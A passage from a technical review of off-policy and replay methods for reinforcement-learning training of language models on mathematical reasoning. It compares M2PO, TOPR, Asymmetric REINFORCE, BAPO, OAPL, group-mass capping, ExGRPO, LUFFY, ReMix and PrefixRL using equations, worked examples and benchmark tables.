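On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary GRPO learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy as $k$ rose from 0 to 256. When Zheng and colleagues removed clipping from the runs with $k = 256$, accuracy climbed well above that of the clipped runs and sometimes matched training on fresh data, but later collapsed. The old rollouts evidently still contained much of what the model needed to learn, but training became unstable without a limit on the ratios.

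To find out what clipping removes, they examined 90 million tokens from updates 800 to 1,200 of a stale-256 run. Tokens whose ratios were further from 1 had higher entropy, meaning that the model's probability was spread more evenly over possible next tokens. This is partly because a token's ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its old probability. In a correct response, a token with an old probability of 0.95 can't have a ratio above 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05, so clipping at 1.2 never removes it, while a token that rises from 0.30 to 0.37 has a ratio of 1.23 and loses its gradient. The tokens clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which tend to begin or connect steps of reasoning. On Qwen2.5-32B, stale-256 GRPO clipped only 1.22% of tokens, compared with 0.05% on fresh data, but those tokens often came at points where the response could follow different lines of reasoning.

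Their method, Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO), sets a limit for the batch instead of for each token. It calculates

$$M_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log\rho_i)^2$$

where $\rho_i$ is the importance ratio of token $i$. This is the same quantity that Park and Chang use to reject whole groups. The average includes only tokens that ordinary clipping could affect, which are those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. If $M_2$ exceeds 0.04, M2PO removes the token with the largest squared log-ratio, recalculates the average over the rest, and repeats until the average is at or below 0.04. The remaining tokens keep their full ratios.

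For example, take ten tokens with positive advantages:

| Tokens | Ratio | $(\log\rho)^2$ each | Clipping at 1.2 | M2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.0024 | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.0688 | drops | keeps |
| 1 | 4 | 1.9218 | drops | drops |

The average over all ten tokens is 0.214, which is above M2PO's limit, so M2PO removes the token with a ratio of 4. The average over the other nine is 0.0245, which is below the limit, so M2PO stops after dropping one token, compared with four for clipping. Without clipping or M2PO, the token with a ratio of 4 would supply 28% of the total weight.

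If every token had the same ratio, M2PO's threshold would limit that ratio to $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, almost the same as ordinary clipping. M2PO keeps more tokens because it limits an average, and most ratios are close enough to 1 to leave room for a few moderately large ones. Like ordinary clipping, it doesn't limit a failure token whose ratio has risen far above 1.

Zheng and colleagues report average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) is a method that clips at the level of whole responses:

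| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, stale-256 | GSPO, stale-256 | M2PO, stale-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | – | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | – | 52.6 |

M2PO beat fresh GRPO or came within half a point of it on every model, and roughly matched it on a coding benchmark with a 1.5B model. Moving from tokens to whole responses made little difference by itself, except on Qwen3-4B. M2PO's threshold needed little tuning because accuracy changed little over a broad range on the two models tested, although very high values led to collapse.

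These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same eight benchmarks, so a run that peaked and then collapsed would still get a good score. The training curves are better evidence of stability, and they show M2PO staying stable at 32B. The table also has no M2PO run on fresh data, so M2PO's 3.6-point lead on Qwen3-1.7B doesn't mean that stale data is better than fresh. M2PO might have gained even more with fresh rollouts.

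### Why old failures are dangerous

Without any correction, and with rewards of +1 and −1, training on old data maximises

$$J=\sum_{y\in T^+}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)-\sum_{y\in T^-}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

where $T^+$ contains the successes and $T^-$ the failures. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so the first sum has an upper limit. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so the optimiser can increase $J$ forever by pushing the probability of a single failure towards zero.

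On-policy training avoids this because the model stops generating a failure once it becomes unlikely, whereas a stored failure stays in the data. Suppose a stored failure had probability 0.20 when the model generated it and has probability 0.01 now. In a simple model with one adjustable score per response, the gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to that score is $1-\pi(y)$, so the uncorrected update still pushes the failure's score down with a strength of 0.99. Multiplying by the importance ratio of 0.05 reduces this to about 0.05. Successes need this correction less, because the push on a success shrinks to 0.01 by the time its probability reaches 0.99.

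Le Roux and colleagues' method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), therefore corrects only the failures:

$$\nabla J=\sum_{y\in T^+}\mu(y)R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)+\sum_{y\in T^-}\mu(y)\min(w,1)\,R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

where $R$ is the reward. They prove that this objective has an upper limit because a failure's weight can fall all the way to zero. Any minimum weight above zero, however small, would remove the limit.

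On GSM8K, TOPR kept improving, while uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were too malformed to grade. Discarding failures also kept training stable but gave substantially lower accuracy, so failures are worth keeping. Truncating the weights of both successes and failures reached a slightly higher peak than TOPR but did worse when successes were scarce. TOPR's tapering seems to make training more robust without raising its peak.

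TOPR's stability may not extend to very stale data. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with TOPR and three other methods at a staleness of 256 updates, using the settings each method's developers recommend, and most broke down early in training.

#### Lowering the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use no importance ratios. They protect against old failures by lowering the baseline:

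$$J=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r(y)-\bar r-\delta)\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\delta$ is a small negative number. If two of eight responses are correct and rewards are +1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the ordinary advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. With $\delta=-0.1$ they become +1.6 and −0.4.

On fresh data, changing the baseline doesn't alter the average gradient. On old data it does, because

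$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=-\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\|\pi)$$

and this is zero only when the two policies agree. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 times this term, which pulls the current policy back towards the behaviour policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the shift in this way, as REINFORCE plus imitation of the old policy's responses. The imitation includes the wrong answers, but for those it only weakens the push downwards.

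The theory behind the method predicts an abrupt change at $\delta=0$. In a simplified model with a separate score for each response, a baseline below the old policy's average reward improves the policy and still lets it produce many different responses. Once the baseline reaches that average, the policy generally ends up producing a single response, which may not be the best one.

Experiments with language models fit this prediction. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and updated the behaviour policy every 250 steps. All seven runs with $\delta=0$ collapsed, while the seven with $\delta=-0.1$ were more stable. Under the same update schedule, Asymmetric REINFORCE also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though the researchers call for further testing. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* also ran a matched comparison of the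 two methods on seven benchmarks, and reports average accuracies of 48.4 for Asymmetric REINFORCE and 46.4 for GRPO. GRPO did better on the three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME.

TOPR, by contrast, did best when successes made up an effective 10–20% of the data. If half the stored answers are correct, reaching that share means raising the baseline from 0 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The two findings are compatible because TOPR reduces a failure's weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce it, so it can safely learn from many failures. Asymmetric REINFORCE has no such mechanism, so it has to give failures less weight from the start.

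Saved probabilities also help balance the loss. Advantages within a group sum to zero, but *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the loss multiplies each one by the response's log-probability. Suppose a success and a failure have advantages of +1 and −1. If the average negative log-probability per token is 0.3 for the success and 0.6 for the failure, the failure contributes twice as much to the loss. The behaviour policy's probabilities normally supply a shared reference scale, and clipping keeps the current policy near it. Reusing data without saved probabilities removes this protection.

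#### Adjusting the clipping range

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, keep the ratios and adjust the clipping limits for every update. BAPO here stands for Balanced Policy Optimization with Adaptive Clipping, and has no connection to Wan and colleagues' Batch Adaptation Policy Optimization. Xi and colleagues found that failure tokens usually outnumber success tokens and contribute more to the loss. They suggest that this is because models write longer responses to hard problems and fail often early in training. Their objective is

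$$J=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\min\big[\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,c_{\mathrm{low}},c_{\mathrm{high}})A_t\big]$$

with the limits chosen so that

$$\frac{P}{P+N}\ge0.4$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the sizes of the contributions from success and failure tokens. The lower limit starts at 0.6 and the upper one at 1.2. If success tokens contribute too little, the algorithm raises the limits in small steps, up to 0.9 and 3.0. Raising the upper limit restores success tokens that clipping had removed. Raising the lower limit removes failure tokens that have already become less likely. For example, a failure token whose probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15 has a ratio of 0.75, so it still gets pushed down when the limit is 0.6 but not when it is 0.8.

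Starting from the same fine-tuned models, BAPO averaged higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and 2025, scoring 66.7 against 64.2 at 7B and 83.5 against 81.7 at 32B. On a Llama-based 3B model, it raised the MATH score from 58.4% to 66.0%. BAPO doesn't guarantee balance, because the limits can reach their maximum before success tokens contribute 40%.

### Training without importance weights

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, argue that importance weights add noise and that the usual repairs, such as deleting tokens or whole responses, waste data. Their method, OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), instead gives each response a target probability. It starts from an objective that charges the policy for moving away from the behaviour policy:

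$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)$$

The best policy for this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\mu(y)\,e^{(r(y)-V^*)/\beta},\qquad V^*=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\mu)=r-V^*$. OAPL estimates $V^*$ from the group and trains the policy to satisfy this equation by minimising the squared error:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}-(r_i-\hat V)\right)^2$$

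Suppose two of eight responses are correct, rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. Then $\hat V=\log[(2e+6)/8]\approx0.36$. The target probability for a correct response is $e^{0.64}\approx1.9$ times its old probability, and the target for a wrong one is $e^{-0.36}\approx0.7$ times. If a wrong response's probability falls below its target, the loss raises it again, so training repeatedly on a stored failure can't keep lowering its probability.

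OAPL still needs saved probabilities because its loss includes the log-ratio. But taking the logarithm turns the whole-response ratio of 7.4 from the earlier example into 2, which makes extreme values much less disruptive.

The derivation uses a single $\beta$, but the experiments use one value to estimate $V^*$ and another in the loss. In the mathematics runs, the researchers tried 1 and 5 for the estimate, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the loss. With 1 for the estimate and 0.01 for the loss, the correct response's target log-ratio in the example would be 64 instead of 0.64. The change per token is modest when a response has thousands of tokens, but the targets no longer describe the optimal policy exactly.

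OAPL beat GRPO on three mathematics competitions when both trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, even though OAPL used much older data. OAPL copied its weights to the generator every 50 updates, and training was also stable when it did this every 100. GRPO's data was nearly on-policy, never more than one iteration old, so the experiment doesn't show whether GRPO would also work with the same lag.

Ritter and colleagues also trained a 14B coding model in two rounds, with about 400 updates on fixed data between weight copies. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a published model with the same starting point, using about 200,000 samples compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. Counting DeepCoder's shorter early samples as half a sample each reduces its total to 580,000. The comparison somewhat favours OAPL because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and had removed problems the starting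 model never solved.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives theoretical support to methods without importance weights. It shows that training on old data requires regularising the policy updates and shaping the data distribution. OAPL meets the first requirement by tying the policy to the model that generated the data. To keep that reference model consistent, OAPL empties its buffer whenever it copies the weights, so its loss can't directly replace the one in a replay system that mixes data from many model versions.

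### Capping a group's total weight

*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* returns to whole-response ratios but limits their average within each group. Its method, group-mass capping (GMC-GRPO), multiplies every ratio in a group by

$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\bar w}\right)$$

where $\bar w$ is the group's average ratio. Suppose four responses have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 6, and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The average is 2, so $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the ratios become 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 3.6. TIC-GRPO, which drops any response with a ratio above $1+\varepsilon$, would remove the last response and leave the others unchanged.

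The paper explains this choice with a convergence analysis, in which the error depends on the gradient estimate's average squared size and its bias. Keeping the average weighted ratio at or below 1.2 gives both methods the same limit on squared size. The limit on bias is proportional to how much of the average ratio a method removes, which in this example is 0.8 for GMC-GRPO and 1.5 for TIC-GRPO. Scaling the whole group also preserves the direction of its gradient. Ratios average 1 over the behaviour policy's responses, so if the policies are close, large groups seldom exceed the cap and GMC-GRPO's bias disappears as groups grow. The bias from dropping individual responses can remain.

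The cap reduces the influence of the whole group, much as VCPO reduces the learning rate for a whole batch. It doesn't make an unbalanced group more informative. The response with a ratio of 6 still supplies 75% of the group's weight after scaling, and the effective sample size stays at about 1.7 out of four.

The researchers compared five methods on Qwen3 models in a simulated asynchronous system, where longer responses arrived later and the average delay was about 140 to 160 updates. These are average accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks, using several sampled answers per problem:

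| Model size | GRPO | GAC | VCPO | TIC-GRPO | GMC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 21.6 | 21.5 | 38.8 | 37.8 | 41.5 |
| 4B | 28.0 | 28.8 | 33.6 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| 8B | 36.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 58.0 | 59.6 |

GMC-GRPO's advantage over TIC-GRPO was smaller when the model always chose its most likely next token. It led by 1.3 points with the 1.7B model and 0.1 with the 8B model, but trailed by 0.8 with the 4B model. In tests with fixed delays on the 1.7B model, the choice of weighting mattered much more when the data was old. All three GRPO variants performed similarly on fresh data, but at a delay of 128 updates, accuracy on MATH-500 was 59.0% for GMC-GRPO, 55.4% for TIC-GRPO and 35.3% for GRPO.

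These comparisons don't include M2PO, and its experiments used different training settings and benchmarks, so the published scores don't show which of the two methods handles stale data better. M2PO is simpler to try in an existing GRPO system because it keeps token-level ratios and changes only which tokens the trainer drops.

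## Combining fresh and old data in one update

Most replay methods train on fresh and old rollouts together. Their *mixed-policy objective* has a term for each source:

$$J(\theta)=(1-s)\,J_{\mathrm{fresh}}(\theta)+s\,J_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta)$$

where $s$ is the replay share. A team has to choose this share, decide whether advantages should compare old rollouts with fresh ones, and pick a *regulariser*, a term or rule that stops the policy from drifting too far or becoming too certain.

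### Joint and separate advantages

RePO calculates advantages for old and fresh answers separately. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, instead put one old correct answer into a group with seven fresh answers to the same prompt. They subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation:

| Fresh answers correct | Old answer (correct) | Each fresh success | Each fresh failure |
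|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | +0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 3 of 7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 of 7 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

The old answer has the most influence when the model can't solve the prompt by itself, and its influence fades as the model improves. If advantages were computed separately for old and fresh answers, a single old success would give no signal, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

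Computing advantages jointly also pulls the policy towards the stored answer. The eight advantages sum to zero and the stored answer's advantage is never negative, so the seven fresh advantages sum to zero or less. With three fresh successes, they sum to −0.5.

Zhan and colleagues prove that exact importance weights keep the gradient correct on average even when advantages are computed over fresh and old answers together, but the proof doesn't cover ExGRPO as they ran it. In the proof, the old answer is a random draw from an earlier policy, weighted by the probability ratio of the whole response. ExGRPO replays only successes, picks the one the model is most certain of, and weights each token by its own ratio.

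### How ExGRPO chooses what to replay

ExGRPO stores the correct answers to prompts that the model solves on some but not all of its eight tries. It sorts the prompts into buckets by their latest success rate, then draws buckets with probabilities that follow a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 1. Every prompt in a bucket is equally likely to be drawn. If a prompt has several stored answers, ExGRPO replays the one with the lowest entropy under the current policy.

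Once the model solves a prompt on every try, the prompt moves to a *retired set* and its answers are removed from the buffer. Replay starts only after the model solves more than 35% of a batch on the first attempt, so that the buffer doesn't fill with poor early answers.

A pilot experiment motivated the focus on medium difficulty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on prompts from only one range of success rates and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Medium prompts gave 42.3%, hard ones 41.6% and easy ones 41.1%, while training on all prompts gave 45.3%. Medium prompts were the best single range by about a point, but every restricted run scored at least three points below the run on all prompts. The medium run also used slightly more prompts per update.

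The evidence for preferring low entropy comes from using a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge the reasoning behind correct answers. Sound reasoning had lower entropy on average, so choosing the lowest-entropy answer should help keep correct answers with faulty reasoning out of training.

With groups of $K=8$, the full objective is

$$J=(1-s)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}C(w_i,A_i)\Big]+s\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\Big(f(w^*)A^*+\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}C(w_i,A_i)\Big)\Big]$$

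Here $C$ is GRPO's clipped term, $w$ is a token's importance ratio, $A$ is the advantage, and the star marks the old answer. The formula omits the average over tokens. The function $f$, called *policy shaping*, comes from Yan and colleagues' work on borrowed solutions. The share $s$ is 0.5 by default.

### ExGRPO's results

ExGRPO beat on-policy training on the mathematics average for all five models:

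| Model | Maths, on-policy | Maths, ExGRPO | General reasoning, on-policy | General reasoning, ExGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.3 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.0 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.2 | 39.3 | 56.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.9 | 23.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

On-policy training of the Llama-3.1-8B base model collapsed. The model solved so few problems that it received little useful signal, its entropy exploded, and it finished below the untrained model's score of 3.7. ExGRPO kept replaying the few successes from early in the run, and training stayed stable. The ExGRPO run didn't use the delayed start because the model might never have reached the threshold.

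The stable Llama run still solved only 6.1% of the mathematics problems. It improved more on general reasoning, but the on-policy model scored 0.6% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would get about 25%. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give answers the grader could read.

The three-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less certain than it looks. With seven buckets, from 1/8 to 7/8 correct, the default bell curve gives the middle bucket 14.7% of draws and each outermost bucket 13.7%. Widening the curve to a standard deviation of 1.5 changes these figures to 14.5% and 14.0%, yet average accuracy fell from 48.3 to 46.2. Such a small change in sampling is unlikely to lower accuracy by two points by itself, so separate runs may vary by about that much. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since accuracy improved on five models, but the outside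 reruns described earlier gave conflicting results on whether ExGRPO beats GRPO.

The same caution applies to the selection rules. Choosing both prompts and answers at random gave an accuracy of 46.1, and choosing the highest-entropy answers gave 46.0. When the researchers returned 10% of the retired prompts to training every 25 steps, accuracy fell to 45.3, the same as on-policy training.

### Why borrowed solutions reduce variety

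LUFFY, the method Yan and colleagues used to add DeepSeek-R1's solutions to each group, also uses joint advantages. It sets R1's probability for each token in those solutions to 1, as if R1 would always write the stored solution, so the token's importance ratio is $\pi$, the current policy's probability for it. If R1 gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.05, the true ratio is 0.1, but LUFFY uses 0.05.

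The plain mixed objective therefore contains $\pi A$ for each borrowed token. A language model calculates a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of $\pi A$ with respect to the token's own logit is

$$\pi(1-\pi)A$$

which is small when the token is very unlikely. With an advantage of 1, a token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, while one with probability 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The model therefore learns nine times as strongly from the token it would probably have written anyway.

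This can reduce entropy quickly. If the model is choosing between two tokens, raising the likelier one's probability from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20. Raising an unlikely token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the entropy from 0.06 to 0.20. The plain objective mostly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, training with this objective lost entropy much faster than on-policy training, and its early lead in accuracy disappeared.

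Policy shaping replaces the ratio with

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+0.1},\qquad f'(x)=\frac{0.1}{(x+0.1)^2}$$

and so multiplies the push by $f'(\pi)$. At a probability of 0.01, $f'$ is 0.1/0.0121 ≈ 8.26 and the push becomes about 0.082. At 0.9, $f'$ is 0.1 and the push becomes 0.009. The unlikely token now gets nine times the push of the likely one.

| Token probability | Plain mix | With shaping | Ordinary imitation |
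|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.10 |

Shaping increases the gradient from tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and reduces it for tokens above that. The increase is at most tenfold, so tokens with a probability near zero still have little effect. By contrast, ordinary imitation, which maximises $\log\pi$, gives those tokens the largest gradients.

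The ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows how much shaping matters:

| Training method | With borrowed solutions | Fresh rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.4 | 45.5 |
| With shaping | 47.8 | 42.0 |
| Without clipping | – | 44.9 |
| With shaping, without clipping | 50.1 | – |

Adding R1's solutions without shaping gave slightly lower accuracy than on-policy training. Shaping then added 3.4 points, and removing the clip on the fresh rollouts added another 2.3. Neither change helped when the model trained only on its own rollouts. Accuracy also dropped noticeably when the constant in $f$ was above or below 0.1.

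The on-policy run's entropy fell almost to zero after about 200 steps, while LUFFY's stayed higher throughout. LUFFY also did better than reinforcement learning with an ordinary imitation loss added, which scored 40.1 and produced excessively long answers. Imitating R1 first and then running reinforcement learning scored 48.2, but took 1,040 GPU-hours compared with LUFFY's 616. On general reasoning, LUFFY's advantage over on-policy training was only half a point.

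Starting from the LUFFY model, further training with ExGRPO, which reuses the model's own successes, raised the mathematics average from 50.1 to 51.4. Continuing with LUFFY raised it to 50.4, while on-policy training lowered it to 48.7. On general reasoning, ExGRPO scored slightly below both alternatives.

### The same function on the model's own answers

ExGRPO saves the old policy's probabilities, so it applies $f$ to a true importance ratio $w$, which can be close to 1 for common and rare tokens alike. Differentiating $f(w)$ shows that each replayed token's ordinary gradient gets multiplied by

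$$w f'(w)=\frac{0.1\,w}{(w+0.1)^2}$$

which is 0.083 when $w=1$. Shaping therefore reduces the influence of a recent answer to about a twelfth. The multiplier peaks at 0.25, for a token whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value.

In LUFFY, shaping favours tokens that are unlikely under the current policy. In ExGRPO, it mainly reduces the weight of replayed answers, while giving relatively more weight to tokens that have become less likely since the policy generated the answer. This could explain why removing shaping lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 41.2, well below on-policy training, and made entropy drop sharply early in the run. Comparing shaping with a fixed weight of about 0.08 on replayed answers would show whether the shape of the function matters or only the size of the weights it produces.

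### ReMix: changing the reference policy

A regulariser can also act on the whole policy. *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReMix, which has a mixed stage followed by an on-policy stage. In the mixed stage, 40% of each batch comes from the two previous policies, and the trainer makes two passes over each batch.

ReMix adjusts the clipping range to allow for drift that happened before the update. Suppose an old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the current policy gives it 0.15 when the update begins. The ratio starts at 1.5, so ordinary clipping at 1.2 would remove the gradient if the token belongs to a correct answer. ReMix centres the range on the starting ratio, which gives 1.3 to 1.7 with $\varepsilon=0.2$. The token's probability can then rise to 0.17 before its gradient disappears.

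The *KL-Convex constraint* replaces the usual KL penalty with a weighted average of two distances:

$$L_{\mathrm{KLC}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{base}})+(1-\lambda)D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{k-1})\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the base model and $\pi_{k-1}$ is the previous policy. Penalizing divergence from the base model protects general skills but opposes every lasting change. Penalizing divergence from the previous policy limits the size of each change without opposing gradual progress. For the first 50 steps $\lambda$ is 1, which gives the ordinary penalty. It then falls by 0.1 every ten steps until it reaches 0.5. If the current policy has a KL divergence of 0.10 from the base model and 0.01 from the previous policy, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the constraint from 0.10 to 0.055.

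*Policy reincarnation* ends the mixed stage at step 50 or 100. The trainer deletes the old rollouts, replaces the original base model with the current policy in the KL constraint, and continues with ordinary PPO or GRPO. Liang and colleagues argue that old data speeds up early learning but that its bias limits final accuracy, so training should drop it partway through.

They removed the parts in turn on a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The second column below leaves out AIME 2024, because that test has only 30 problems and the model answered each one once:

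| Method | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 500 steps | 49.56 | 52.8 |
| ReMix, 350 steps | 52.10 | 56.0 |
| Without the extra pass over each batch | 50.63 | 54.1 |
| Without the KL-Convex constraint | 49.36 | 54.2 |
| Without reincarnation | 47.26 | 54.1 |
| Without all three | 48.70 | 50.9 |

Reincarnation looks by far the most important part on the five-benchmark average, where removing it alone does more harm than removing all three parts. Most of that difference comes from AIME, where the run without reincarnation solved five fewer problems than full ReMix. On the other four benchmarks, removing any one part lowers scores by about two points, and mixing in old data without any of the three does worse than PPO. The 40% share of old data therefore seems to depend on these safeguards.

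Liang and colleagues report that ReMix needed 30 to 450 times fewer rollouts than other teams' strongest models. Those models used different data and training settings, so the comparison with PPO is more informative. ReMix scored 52.10 after 79,000 rollouts, and PPO scored 50.61 after 230,000. PPO generated 256 rollouts per step, and at that rate ReMix's 350 steps would have taken about 90,000. Replay therefore directly saved only about 12% of the rollouts over those steps, and the rest of the saving came from needing fewer steps than PPO.

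At 7B, ReMix scored 64.39 after 75 steps, while PPO scored 60.34 after 200. ReMix's rollout count at step 75 is too low for a run that had switched to fully fresh batches at step 50, so the best 7B model probably came from the mixed stage, before reincarnation could have contributed.

### Choosing the replay share

ExGRPO provides a direct test of the share on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Share of prompts from the buffer | Old answers among all rollouts | Maths average |
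|---|---|---|
| 0% (on-policy) | 0% | 45.3 |
| 25% | 3.1% | 46.4 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 48.3 |
| 75% | 9.4% | 44.8 |

A 50% share of old data worked best, while 75% did slightly worse than on-policy training, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to too little exploration. The differences are not much larger than the unexplained variation in the bell-curve test, so the results are better evidence against a very high share than for exactly 50%.

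The middle column matters when applying this result elsewhere, because each replayed prompt in ExGRPO has one old answer and seven fresh ones. At the default share of 50% replayed prompts, only one rollout in sixteen is old. A system that takes whole groups from the buffer would use eight times as much old data at the same 50% setting.

| Method | Old answers among all rollouts | Where they come from |
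|---|---|---|
| ExGRPO | 6% | The model's earlier successes |
| RLEP | 11% | Successes from a finished run |
| LUFFY | 12.5% | A stronger model |
| ReMix, first stage | 40% | The two previous policies |
| RePO, last pass through the data | up to 50% | Earlier answers to the same prompt |

The two methods with the highest shares of old data limit replay to part of the run, and ReMix also uses only very recent data. Too much old data can change how a model reasons as well as its accuracy. Liang and colleagues found that off-policy training favoured shorter answers, and that self-reflection, where the model rechecks its own work, collapsed when the data was severely off-policy.

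The right share of old data also depends on why the team is using replay. ExGRPO generates only 6% fewer rollouts than on-policy training, and its average step took 19% longer on the 7B model, so it uses extra compute to gain accuracy. A team that needs to cut generation has to replace far more fresh answers with old ones. A reasonable first trial is 40% recent data in an early stage, with an on-policy run for comparison. For old successes or borrowed solutions on hard prompts, one per group is a safer start, and the share can fall once the model solves those prompts without them.

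### PrefixRL: continuing from old answers

Old successes are most valuable on very hard problems, but they are also hardest to train on there. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 problems that a Llama-3.1-8B reasoning model had failed on all 512 tries. They kept sampling until they had one correct answer to each. Whenever every fresh attempt at a problem failed, they added the stored answer to the update, using clipped token-level importance weights.

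Training became unstable. The stored answers were so unlikely under the current policy that some tokens had weights around 0.001. The gradients were noisy and eventually spiked, and the reward collapsed. This shows that adding correct answers to a batch is not enough when the model would almost never write them. It was not a test of LUFFY's stability, because LUFFY has no true importance ratios and the paper includes it only as a separate baseline.

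Their alternative, PrefixRL, puts the beginning of the old answer into the prompt. The current model writes the rest, and only the new tokens contribute to the gradient. The method resembles retrospective replay, but takes its beginnings from answers known to be correct and needs no critic to find them. If $x$ is a problem, $h$ the beginning of its stored answer and $z$ the continuation, the objective is

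$$\max_\pi\ \sum_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]+\sum_{x,h}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,h)}[r(x,hz)]$$

The researchers cut each answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, then trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems alongside the 1,000 originals. Starting from a good prefix makes a group of tries much more likely to include both a success and a failure. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a group of eight tries has a 0.8% chance of including both. If a prefix raises the success rate to 20%, the chance is 83%.

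Setlur and colleagues prove that training on both the original and the prefixed problems doesn't change what the best policy is, provided the stored answers are correct and some policy could write all of them. Such a policy would get full reward on both sets of problems, so any policy that maximises the total reward must also get full reward on the originals. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy.

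In practice, what the model learns from prefixed problems must transfer to the original problems. Setlur and colleagues call this transfer *back-generalisation* and tested it by training only on prefixed problems. Accuracy improved first at prefix lengths near those used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally on problems with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy on the original problems improved more slowly, but the improvement was still measurable after 800 steps.

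The model can learn to abandon an approach found in its prefixes instead of simply memorising them. On one problem, it initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem in nearly 90% of its continuations, because many of the prefixes mentioned it. Training steadily reduced this and increased the use of Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in under 2% of answers. The same shift occurred when the model received no prefix. This evidence comes from tracking keywords on a single problem, so it doesn't show how often the model abandons an approach in the prefix.

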